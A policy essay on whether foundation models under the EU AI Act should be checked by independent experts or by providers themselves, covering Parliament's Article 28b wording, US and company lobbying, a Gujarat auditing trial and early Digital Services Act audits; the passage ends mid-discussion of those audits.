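# Independent expert checks on foundation models under the EU AI Act, and the case for internal checks

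## Self-assessment and outside assessment in the AI Act as first proposed, 2021–2022

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers adopted the final text in 2024. Much of the debate, both before and after adoption, has been about whether the companies that build the largest AI models may check those models themselves or whether independent experts must take part.

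A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and that it or others can then adapt to many tasks. The term comes from a Stanford University paper of August 2021. The European Parliament later adopted most of the paper's definition, according to *Byte by byte*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's critical account of lobbying over the Act. Training generally relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict held-back parts of its data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the data by hand. One such model can power a chatbot, a coding tool and software that sorts job applications.

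Training costs so much that few companies build the largest models. In 2023 the main ones were American: Google, Meta, OpenAI (which works closely with Microsoft) and Anthropic (a partner of Amazon). France had hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up launched that May. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each settle on an amended version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in a trilogue, a closed negotiation to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve. The Commission's official role in the trilogue is to mediate. Trilogue drafts are not normally public, and some of what outsiders know about what companies asked for in the AI Act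 comes from freedom of information requests to the Swedish government. The Council settled its position on the Act in December 2022, and Parliament did so in June 2023.

### Four kinds of check

People on both sides of the dispute use "testing", "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, and they often talk past each other as a result.

Internal checks include a provider's own testing and internal audit. Throughout development, the provider's staff run model evaluations, which systematically test what the model can do and how it behaves, and do red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find the model's weaknesses. Internal audit is a review by employees who are separate from the development team and report to the board. These employees may never touch the model, since their job is largely to establish whether the testing followed the company's rules.

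Outsiders can also evaluate a model, and then a great deal depends on who picked them. A provider may hire or invite an evaluator on terms that the two of them negotiate (under the later Code of Practice, an "independent external evaluator"). Or a regulator may appoint experts who work on its behalf, whether or not the provider likes the choice. The usual arrangements look like this, though contracts and laws vary:

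| Kind of check | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What access the checker gets | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own testing | The provider | The provider | Potentially everything, including unreleased versions and training data | The provider, which decides what to publish |
| Internal audit | The provider's board or senior management | The provider | Whatever the board orders, including staff and internal records | The board, and outsiders only if the company or a law discloses it |
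| Evaluation by outsiders whom the provider chooses | The provider | Usually the provider, sometimes the evaluator's own funders | Whatever the provider agrees to | The provider, and others as the agreement allows |
| Evaluation by outsiders whom a regulator appoints | The regulator | The regulator, from public money or industry fees | Whatever the law entitles the regulator to demand | The regulator, which may publish within confidentiality rules |

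Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. In a black-box test, they send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In a white-box test, they can examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box tests fall in between. A fully independent outsider with only black-box access may learn less about a model than an employee would in an afternoon, but the employee is less independent because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

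*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, handle this trade-off in fields such as aviation, medical software and company accounts. It splits an audit into three jobs that different people can do: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Across the nine cases, public bodies did more where the information was sensitive, checking a firm's claims was costly, the risks were uncertain and third parties could be harmed.

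Stein and colleagues think advanced AI fits that description. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially grey-box and white-box ones, and that private auditors under public oversight handle most black-box tests and reviews of a company's governance and security. Their work is a useful overview but weaker evidence, because they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. They assume that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions.

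### Conformity assessment in product law

Long before they began regulating AI, EU lawmakers had set rules on who assesses many other products. A toy, a machine or a medical device may go on sale only after a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the product meets its legal requirements. For each class of product, lawmakers choose from a common set of procedures, some of which require an outside body while others leave the assessment to the manufacturer. In a note on these procedures, the European Commission treats them all as leading to the same level of conformity, so a self-assessed product has the same legal standing as one assessed by an outside body.

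Self-assessment is a common way to show that a product meets EU rules. The manufacturer tests the product, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration that the product conforms and attaches the CE mark, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU. European Accreditation, the association of the national bodies that accredit testing laboratories and certifiers, says that manufacturers carry out the assessment themselves in many cases, and that an outside body is involved only where lawmakers require one. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product in both cases.

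The outside body is called a notified body. It is an organisation, usually an accredited testing or certification company, that a member state has designated for the task and notified to the European Commission. The Commission's *Notified bodies* guidance describes a notified body's work as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest". The state decides which organisations may do the work, but the manufacturer normally chooses among them and pays the fee. Product law even allows a manufacturer to have an in-house assessment body, which comes close to internal audit.

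Legal requirements tend to be broad (a machine must be safe, an AI system must be accurate and robust). Harmonised standards turn them into detailed technical specifications that an assessor can check a product against. Under the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standardisation body adopts at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use other specifications, even its own, but according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance it must then explain in more detail how the product complies.

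Standards matter to both routes, but self-assessment depends on them more. A notified body provides an independent check even where the criteria are vague. A manufacturer that assesses itself without a standard is interpreting the law and judging its own product against that interpretation. Some product laws reflect this by letting a manufacturer skip the notified body only if it has applied all the relevant standards.

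### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission carried this system over to AI. It proposed to ban a few uses, impose duties on "high-risk" systems and leave most other AI nearly free of new rules. There were two groups of high-risk systems. The first was safety components of products that already needed outside assessment, such as certain machines and medical devices. The second was stand-alone systems for listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Providers of both would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and show that they had met them before putting a system on the market.

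AI inside regulated products would go through the existing procedures for those products, including any that involved notified bodies. In seven of the eight stand-alone areas, the provider would assess itself by "internal control", without a notified body. It would check its own quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that its development process matched the documentation.

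Biometric systems, such as face recognition, were only a partial exception. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal says that remote biometric identification would go to outside assessment, but Article 43 of the proposal let a provider that had applied harmonised standards choose between internal control and a notified body. The notified body was compulsory only if the provider had not fully applied such standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. It had to be independent of the provider, anyone else with an economic interest in the system and the provider's competitors. The provider could choose any notified body, unless the system was for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case a public supervisory authority would take the notified body's place.

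The Commission's reasons for relying so heavily on self-assessment concerned timing more than principle. It said that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of stand-alone AI, that the sector was very innovative, and that expertise in auditing it was only beginning to develop. Its 2020 public consultation had drawn 1,215 contributions. Among respondents who took a position on enforcement, more than half, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment beforehand combined with official enforcement afterwards. The Commission limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and reserved the power to extend it later to the other seven areas, depending on how well internal control had worked and whether notified bodies had the capacity.

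The proposal combined self-assessment with legally enforceable outside scrutiny, which would come mostly after release and mostly in response to some sign of trouble. Once a system was on the market, national authorities could demand full access to the data used to train and test it and, where necessary and on a reasoned request, its source code. They could also evaluate a system they suspected of posing a risk, and order the provider to fix or withdraw it. This approach is reasonable for a product whose failures show up one at a time and which an authority can recall, but less clearly so for a model on which thousands of other products depend.

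The proposal had no rules for foundation models. The Commission classified systems by their intended purpose, and a foundation model has no single purpose. A company that turned one into hiring software would have to assess the hiring software, but the developer of the underlying model had no specific obligations to the authorities. The closest the text came was a recital in the non-binding preamble, which listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate "as appropriate" with the providers and users of AI systems. Few people in Brussels would have seen this as an obvious gap in April 2021, four months before the Stanford paper that gave foundation models their name.

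### The Council's position and the arrival of ChatGPT

National governments were the first to try to fill this gap. The Council of the EU's agreed negotiating position, the *General approach* (2022), added a title on "general purpose AI systems". These are systems that providers intend for generally applicable functions, such as question answering, translation or speech recognition, and that others can build into many further systems. The category was wider than foundation models because it could include an ordinary speech recogniser.

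A general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements once the Commission had adapted them. The Commission would hold a consultation, carry out a detailed impact assessment, and set out the adapted requirements in an implementing act (secondary legislation over which member states have a say) within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Council then prescribed a shortened form of internal control, in which providers would assess their own compliance but skip the step of checking their quality management systems. Providers would also have to give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed to comply.

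A provider could escape these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions for its system. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. No outsider took part before release, so it is hard to see who would have tested the provider's good faith at that stage.

The Council added a central pool of independent experts to support enforcement, and EU testing facilities that would give the authorities independent technical advice. Governments thus accepted that regulators might need outside expertise, but left the assessment before release to the provider.

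Corporate Europe Observatory criticizes the Council for postponing the hard questions, and links this to intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted the burden of compliance to fall on the businesses using their models. The text clearly does postpone these questions, but it is harder to establish how far lobbying was the cause, because governments had their own motive. In its explanatory note, the Council stresses that an implementing act would leave member states the final say.

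The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The new title was therefore not a response to ChatGPT, although ministers did not adopt the Council's position until 6 December.

Parliament, by contrast, was still working on its text when ChatGPT was released. Its members had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer, and the lead committees did not plan to vote until early 2023. ChatGPT gave them a concrete example of a system with no fixed purpose and a very large number of users. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members leading work on the file, proposed classifying as high-risk any AI system that could produce complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Members registered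 67 meetings with outside parties about AI that month, more than in any other month that year. The American Chamber of Commerce, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those they met most often.

By June, Parliament had replaced that proposal with separate duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b, including a call to involve independent experts.

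## Parliament's call for independent experts and the US response, 2023

Parliament's drafts mentioned independent experts by mid-April 2023, in firmer language than Parliament finally adopted. The *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a working draft from that month, uses two phrases for the people its drafters wanted to bring in. One of them, "competent evaluators", appears only in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. The recital lists testing for unforeseen vulnerabilities, "including by competent evaluators", among the requirements for foundation models. A provider's own red team could be competent, so this phrase alone would not have required evaluators from outside the company.

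The new Article 28b, in the draft's binding part, would have required providers to involve "independent experts" both in reducing a model's foreseeable risks and in evaluating its safety and other qualities. It gave them no alternative to using such experts.

Parliament's two lead committees agreed on a revised text on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's vote summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). By then the drafters had loosened both clauses. The June wording below comes from the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

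| Provider's duty | April draft | Parliament's position, June |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, Article 28b(2)(a) in June | "with the involvement of independent experts" | "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts" |
| Reach appropriate levels of safety and other qualities, Article 28b(2)(c) in June | "through model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" | "through appropriate methods such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts" |

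Point (a) concerns risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The provider would have to address these risks before and throughout development, and document any it could not remove. Point (c) concerns the model's performance, predictability, interpretability (how far people can understand its workings), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. Both points applied to foundation models of every size, including open-source ones.

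### How binding the clauses were

Article 28b would have required a provider to show, before releasing a foundation model, that it had found and reduced the foreseeable risks and that the model met the required levels. But the provider could have chosen the method. "Such as" normally introduces an example, so a provider that used another appropriate method would have complied without involving any outsider.

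Point (c) is slightly harder to parse because the words "documented analysis, and extensive testing" follow the reference to experts. These could be further examples or separate, mandatory duties. Expert involvement is only an example on either reading.

The example would still have had some influence, because a regulator deciding whether purely internal testing was "appropriate" would naturally have compared it with the method that Parliament named in both places. Providers also had to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, including harmonised standards. If outside evaluation had become normal practice, or standards bodies had written it into a standard, providers would have found it harder to justify omitting it. Either change might have taken years, and the companies would have had a say in it. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous participant in standard-setting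 who describes large technology companies as leading the work on AI.

People read the clauses differently at the time, and the split did not follow the usual camps. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper for the trilogue, called expert involvement "mandatory" and asked negotiators to remove it. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) also said that Parliament's text "prescribes" the involvement of experts, although Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, wanted stronger rules. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on Inside Privacy (2023), went through the main duties in the committees' May text without mentioning experts. Their post was short, so the omission proves little, but the clauses evidently did not strike them as a major new burden.

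Microsoft's word is too strong for what Parliament adopted, though it would have fit the April draft. A cautious company lawyer might still have advised treating the named example as the safe course, so the clause could have felt mandatory to the people who had to comply with it.

### What Parliament left undefined

Parliament did not say in Article 28b who counts as independent, but it did set such a rule for notified bodies in the same set of amendments. It kept the Commission's independence requirement for those bodies and added a cooling-off period. The employees who carry out an assessment must not have sold the provider, or any company connected to it, other services on the same matter in the previous 12 months, and must commit to selling none in the following 12.

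"Involvement" was just as open to interpretation and could mean months of hands-on testing, a review of the provider's test plan or a single meeting. Point (a) covered work before and throughout development, which implied that experts would see unfinished models. But Article 28b gave them no right to see anything, including the model, its training data and the provider's internal test results.

Parliament also did not say who would choose and pay the experts. Since the duty fell on the provider, the provider would presumably have done both.

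The proposed rules were a little clearer about what would happen to the experts' findings. Providers would have had to register each foundation model in an EU database, and the April draft required the entry to describe the results of "relevant internal and external testing". They would also have had to document their compliance in a quality management system and keep technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. But the provider would have written the database entry itself. Article 28b did not require it to publish the experts' report, send the report to a regulator, or explain why it had rejected their advice.

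Under this wording, a provider could have asked a professor of its choice to comment on a test plan, ignored the comments, and truthfully said that it had involved an independent expert.

### What civil society groups wanted

Mozilla raised this risk in its letter of 10 August 2023 to Parliament's lead negotiators. It welcomed the reference to experts but warned that, without criteria for their independence or the nature of their involvement, the reference could become a "performative check-box exercise". Mozilla did not propose criteria for these experts, but it did say that the AI Office should be advised on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, by experts "without current industry affiliation or vested interests". It was concerned that developers often write the benchmarks for their own models.

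That description would also have been a reasonable start for Article 28b, though the word "current" makes it lenient. Someone who had left a provider the month before would count as independent, unless they still held shares and so had a vested interest.

Other groups wanted formal assessment instead of expert involvement. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) sets out the demands of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. The institute wanted a notified body to examine the quality management system and technical documentation of each provider of general-purpose AI, whereas the Council had wanted providers to assess themselves. It also wanted accredited auditors to test for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons, unethical behaviour and risks to society as a whole. Providers would be able to release a system only after the auditors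 had signed off on its certification, and would have to show adequate safeguards and disclose the remaining risks.

Brakel and Uuk mainly argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to every sector that uses it. They said smaller European companies building on such systems would struggle to correct design choices they had not made, while the original developers could afford the cost. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had, as they pointed out, acknowledged a need for independent audits before release, but this did not amount to support for a legal duty.

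The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London and Brussels, supported Article 28b in full and wanted to build on it. Its paper *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposes third-party conformity assessment for foundation models before they enter the market. Notified bodies would carry out the assessments with help from accredited auditors, and the developer would bear the burden of proof. The assessors would have full access to the training data and to the model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. If regulators lacked the expertise to oversee these assessments at first, they could call on their own independent experts.

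The institute compared foundation models to the highest-risk medical devices in the United States, which are also complex, novel and hard to predict. Besides an assessment before release, it wanted continuing access to models on the market for vetted researchers and legal protection for people who audit in good faith. It thought the assessment alone would not be enough, because companies can game a one-off test, as Volkswagen did with vehicle emissions, and a model's behaviour can change when others adapt it.

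The institute's evidence is weaker than its wording suggests. It writes that self-assessments and audits under contract "have consistently been proven to be lower quality" than accredited third-party or government audits, but it cites two works, neither about AI. One is a review of research on the independence of company auditors. The other, by Bennett and colleagues (2013), examined vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that private garages passed more cars when they had more local competitors. This is good evidence that customers who can go elsewhere get lenient tests. It also counts against notified bodies, which manufacturers normally choose and pay. Accreditation may reduce the leniency, but the commercial relationship is much the same.

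RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, proposed a smaller change that would have dealt with the vagueness of "involvement". It wanted model evaluation "conducted by independent experts", so a provider could not comply by running the tests itself and asking an outsider for comments. RCG would have applied this requirement only to "frontier" models, highly capable ones whose training exceeded a set threshold.

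### The American non-papers

The US government had commented on the Act long before Parliament proposed a role for experts. In October 2022 it sent a non-paper, an unofficial position document, to selected officials in some EU capitals and the Commission, as Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022) reported. Much of it repeated feedback that Washington had given EU lawmakers in March. The non-paper responded to the Czech presidency's latest draft of the Council's position, which the Council was then finishing.

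The main request on general-purpose AI in the U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* was to separate the duties and liability of the original developer from those of companies that later use its system for high-risk purposes. The U.S. government argued that the developer may not know how or in what setting others will use its system, so making every developer follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". This argument is fair for risks that depend on the setting, such as how a hospital will use a chatbot, but much weaker for risks in the model itself, because a developer can test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing who its customers are.

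The US also wanted the Council to delete any duty on developers to share trade secrets with companies building on their systems, or at least to clarify the text and ensure compensation. It asked for limits on authorities' power to demand source code when "necessary", including a definition of that word, a right of appeal, and a role for the code's owner in discussing whether another method would work. It also asked for time to accredit assessment bodies, because a shortage of notified bodies could delay products that needed outside certification under the Act.

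The non-paper generally sought to place more conditions on access and to move duties away from the original developer. Euractiv pointed out that the leading developers were American. The non-paper did not oppose outside assessment as such, and it could not have addressed the experts in Article 28b because that article did not yet exist. The Council kept its rules on general-purpose AI that December despite the non-paper, so the US did not get its main request.

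In August 2023, after Parliament had adopted its position, the US sent another non-paper, this time with specific "suggested edits". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico, the US recommended that experts controlling foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent, not necessarily fully independent".

The wording comes from that second-hand account, so it needs to be read with some care. Only "sufficiently" is in inner quotation marks, so it is probably the American edit itself, and the rest may be Politico's explanation. The account gives no reason for the edit and does not show exactly where in Article 28b the word would have gone, but it does show that the US was willing to keep the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the edit as support for large technology companies. The edit did go in the direction they wanted, but Microsoft went further a few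 weeks later and asked for the references to experts to be removed altogether.

In early October 2023, Bloomberg reported on further US documents it had obtained, which may or may not include the August non-paper. The State Department had analysed the Act, mainly Parliament's version, and edited some provisions line by line, according to *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*, the Borneo Bulletin's reprint of the story. The department warned that compliance costs would favour large firms and drive jobs and investment out of Europe, and it preferred rules on how people use models to rules on how companies develop them. The Next Web summarised the story on 6 October in *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023). Bloomberg also reported that some American officials were becoming more open to mandatory rules, so the US position may have been less settled than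 a single document suggests.

The State Department also complained that some of Parliament's terms were "vague or undefined". This was true of "independent expert", and adding "sufficiently" would have made the term vaguer.

### What "sufficiently" independent could permit

The obvious questions are what the independence must be sufficient for, and who decides. Without an answer in the law, the provider would decide first, when it chose its experts, and a regulator might or might not disagree later. "Fully independent" had no definition for model experts either. The nearest yardstick in 2023 was the rule for notified bodies, and it is more permissive than it sounds. (The EU has since written an independence test for Commission-appointed experts.)

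A notified body can be paid by the manufacturer and still count as independent, so an evaluation fee would probably have been acceptable with or without the American edit. The word "sufficiently" could matter for other payments. For example, it could let a model expert advise a provider on safety and assess the same work a few months later, which Parliament's 12-month rule would have stopped a notified body's employees from doing. Research grants raise a similar problem. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, earlier research had found that a significant number of European AI experts receive funding from large technology companies. A ban on all such funding would considerably shrink the pool of experts, but with no limit, a professor could assess the company that pays for their laboratory.

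Providers also normally choose their own notified bodies, so even a strict reading of "independent" might have allowed them to choose their experts. A provider with that choice can look for a lenient expert at the start and decline to invite a harsh one back. Even an expert with no other tie to the company may know that the next contract depends on the current report.

Many of the people who know how to test large models learned to do it at the companies that build them. Someone who left last month and still owns shares is much less independent than someone who left five years ago and sold them, but the word "sufficiently" could cover both. A workable rule would set a waiting period and require experts to give up any shares, which would keep most of the expertise available.

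Suppose that Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, also owned part of a testing company. The tester would have no direct link to OpenAI, but both would answer to a shareholder that gained from a successful release. This influence is less direct than a fee and easier to overlook. The notified-body rule might not cover it, because the rule refers to "operators" with an economic interest in the system, and a pure investor is not obviously an operator.

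There is a reasonable case for requiring less than full independence. If the law had excluded everyone with any tie to the industry, few people who could do the work would have been left, and an evaluator without ties is of little use if they cannot find the problem. But lawmakers who accept that argument can do more than qualify "independent" with an adverb. They can list the ties they will tolerate, require experts to disclose them and let a public body judge the hard cases.

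### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether how auditors are chosen and paid changes what they report, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own outside auditor.

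Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the usual system. For the treatment group they changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
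- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the usual system, the audits were highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The economists took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

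The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants' pollution also fell by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

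Formal independence achieved little in Gujarat, which matters for the argument over "sufficiently". The auditors there were separate firms, but they still told the regulator what their customers wanted it to hear. The same weakness could affect the experts in Article 28b, whom the provider would presumably have chosen and paid, and the notified bodies that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute preferred. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a mandatory fee on large developers, which resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but the fee was meant to fund the AI Office, and the institute did not suggest that a public body should assign the auditors.

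The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, so a law that copied only the cheapest change could well have less effect.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than measurements of a factory's emissions. The law sets a numerical limit on emissions, and a second team with the same equipment can check the first team's measurement. In 2023 there was no agreed limit for most dangerous capabilities of AI models, and two competent teams could get different results because they asked the model different questions. This makes false reports harder to detect, and paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult because honest ones may disagree.

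Gujarat's random assignment of auditors to plants would also be hard to copy. The state had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to cover them. Only a handful of companies build the largest models, few outsiders can test them well, and the best evaluator for biological weapons may know little about cybersecurity. A regulator, rather than the company, could still choose the evaluator by matching skills to the model.

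Some AI evaluators also have reasons to be honest that the Gujarat auditors lacked. They may publish under their own names, depend on their reputation among other researchers, or receive money from funders outside the industry. The trial did not examine such evaluators, test the effects of past employment or shared investors, or compare outside auditors with a company's own staff.

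## The companies' case for internal checks and the replies to it

In its trilogue paper of 11 September 2023, Microsoft proposed to "remove references to 'independent experts'" from both points of Article 28b that mentioned them. Microsoft wrote that it had already "committed to arrange access for auditing by independent experts" for new and highly capable models it might develop. But it opposed a "strict and blanket requirement" to involve them in developing every foundation model, which it called disproportionate. It also thought the requirement unworkable, because the market for such audits was new and short of expertise, and because nobody knew who would qualify as an independent expert.

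Parliament's wording arguably already let a provider's own staff do all the work, so the deletion would mainly have removed the example a regulator might have used to judge their testing.

Microsoft proposed another edit in the same paper that could have mattered more. It wanted providers to deal with "identified" risks instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, because a developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with its model. *EU AI Act* (2023), a paper for the trilogue by the Polish business federation Confederation Lewiatan, makes the same argument. But a provider that checks its own model also decides how hard to look, and under this edit it would have had no duty to deal with a risk it had never searched for. OpenAI had raised a similar problem in a September 2022 white paper for EU officials. It criticised a Council draft that denied an exemption to providers with good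 reason to expect misuse, warning that such a rule could encourage them "to turn a blind eye to potential risks".

By mid-October 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators were considering a new top tier of "very capable foundation models" that independent auditors would regularly check. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, written that month, Google argued largely against the tiers under discussion. It wrote that "mandates for universal red-teaming by external parties are disproportionate" and that access to proprietary systems "needs to remain a measure of last resort". Google saw value in risk assessment, which could include internal red-teaming, but did not want the law to prescribe the method. For the most advanced models, it wanted the Commission to work out the details with industry and AI experts in a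 code of practice.

Meta's position on independent experts is harder to establish. Meta gave governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' working document, with a column headed "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would have gone. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the table and reports Meta's objections on copyright and environmental reporting, but quotes nothing from Meta about the experts.

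OpenAI wrote its white paper too early to comment on Parliament's clause. Its clearest statement from that year is *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a June reply to a US government consultation. OpenAI wrote that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models improve. It also supported licences for future generations of the most capable models, which might require a risk assessment before release. It left open how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, and what they should assess a model against. At the time, OpenAI itself recruited its outside testers, mostly from universities and industry, and decided what to change in response to their findings.

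Corporate Europe Observatory summed up the companies' wishes as checks "undertaken internally only". This is a fair description of what the law would have permitted if Microsoft and Google had got their way, but the companies were willing to do more than that. Microsoft had promised outside audits, and OpenAI already used outside testers. Google and Microsoft opposed a legal duty to use outside testers, but neither objected to outside testing that a company arranges for itself. However, a company that arranges its own audits can also narrow them, postpone them or keep the results to itself.

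### The promises to the White House

About seven weeks before Microsoft's paper, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, starting with "internal and external red-teaming". The companies agreed to develop a testing regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for every major public release within scope. The testing would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harms such as discrimination.

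Most of the companies already did red-teaming with their own staff. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the change was that all of them had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The commitments were about as vague as Article 28b. They did not define independence, guarantee the experts any particular access or give them a say over release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that they also left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could have released a model equal to GPT-4 without being obliged to have it tested by outsiders.

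Microsoft could therefore promise outside audits in July and oppose Parliament's Article 28b in September without contradicting itself, because the article applied to models of every size. Google's position is harder to reconcile with the White House text, which calls for public reports on major new models that include "the results of adversarial testing". In October, Google asked EU governments not to require companies to share red-team results and to accept disclosure of the methods instead.

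The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and White House officials called them a "bridge to regulation". The commitments are useful evidence that outside testing was feasible for the largest developers, but they are a poor substitute for a law because a company can drop them when a rival is about to release first, which is probably when testing matters most.

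### Too few qualified auditors

Microsoft, Google and the Polish Confederation Lewiatan all wrote that too few people could do the independent checks. Lewiatan expected trouble complying because of "the lack of such experts on the market". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), replying to the same American consultation as OpenAI, reported "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit while practitioners and standards were still lacking.

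The companies' argument was right in 2023, when few outsiders had tested a large model in depth. A strict duty to use independent experts might have delayed releases while providers waited for the same few people. It might also have created a market for certificates from people who did not know what to look for.

But few firms train auditors for audits that nobody has to buy, so a shortage before the law exists is weak evidence of a shortage a few years after it. The number of audits also depends on which providers the requirement covers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that about ten providers would fall into the top tier that negotiators were discussing in October. Finding competent evaluators for ten companies is difficult, but much easier than finding them for every developer of a foundation model.

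### A test case: audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has partly tested independent checks through the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, which requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Google's (2025) report on its own audits, the auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The Commission issued the detailed rules for these audits on 20 October 2023, within days of Google's paper on foundation models. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) treats the audit requirement, along with similar powers in British law, as the foundation of a new algorithm-auditing industry.

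Auditors appeared quickly. By the end of 2024, nineteen services had published audit reports. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) counted seventeen by three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat.

These firms did find fault with their clients. Compact (2026), a journal linked to KPMG, found negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's, and for 19 of the 23 services audited in the second round. Most opinions on individual obligations were still favourable. According to KPMG (2026), positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but it is one of the auditors, and more lenient auditing could also have produced these figures.

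Many of the problems were in areas that an auditor can check largely from documents and procedures. KPMG lists terms and conditions, systems for users to report illegal content, and transparency reports among the common difficulties. The duties most like evaluating an AI model are in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to fundamental rights and public health. Albert found that auditors in the first round mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for this. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these two articles. Auditors gave four other services no opinion on the central duties because the Commission was investigating those services and, the auditors said, might hold evidence they had not seen.

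*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism. Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and drew mainly on EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube. EY had agreed with Meta that it would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. It copied the legal text into its report as the audit criterion and added Meta's definition where the text was vague. EY also gave little detail about its testing. For example, it reported checking whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission".

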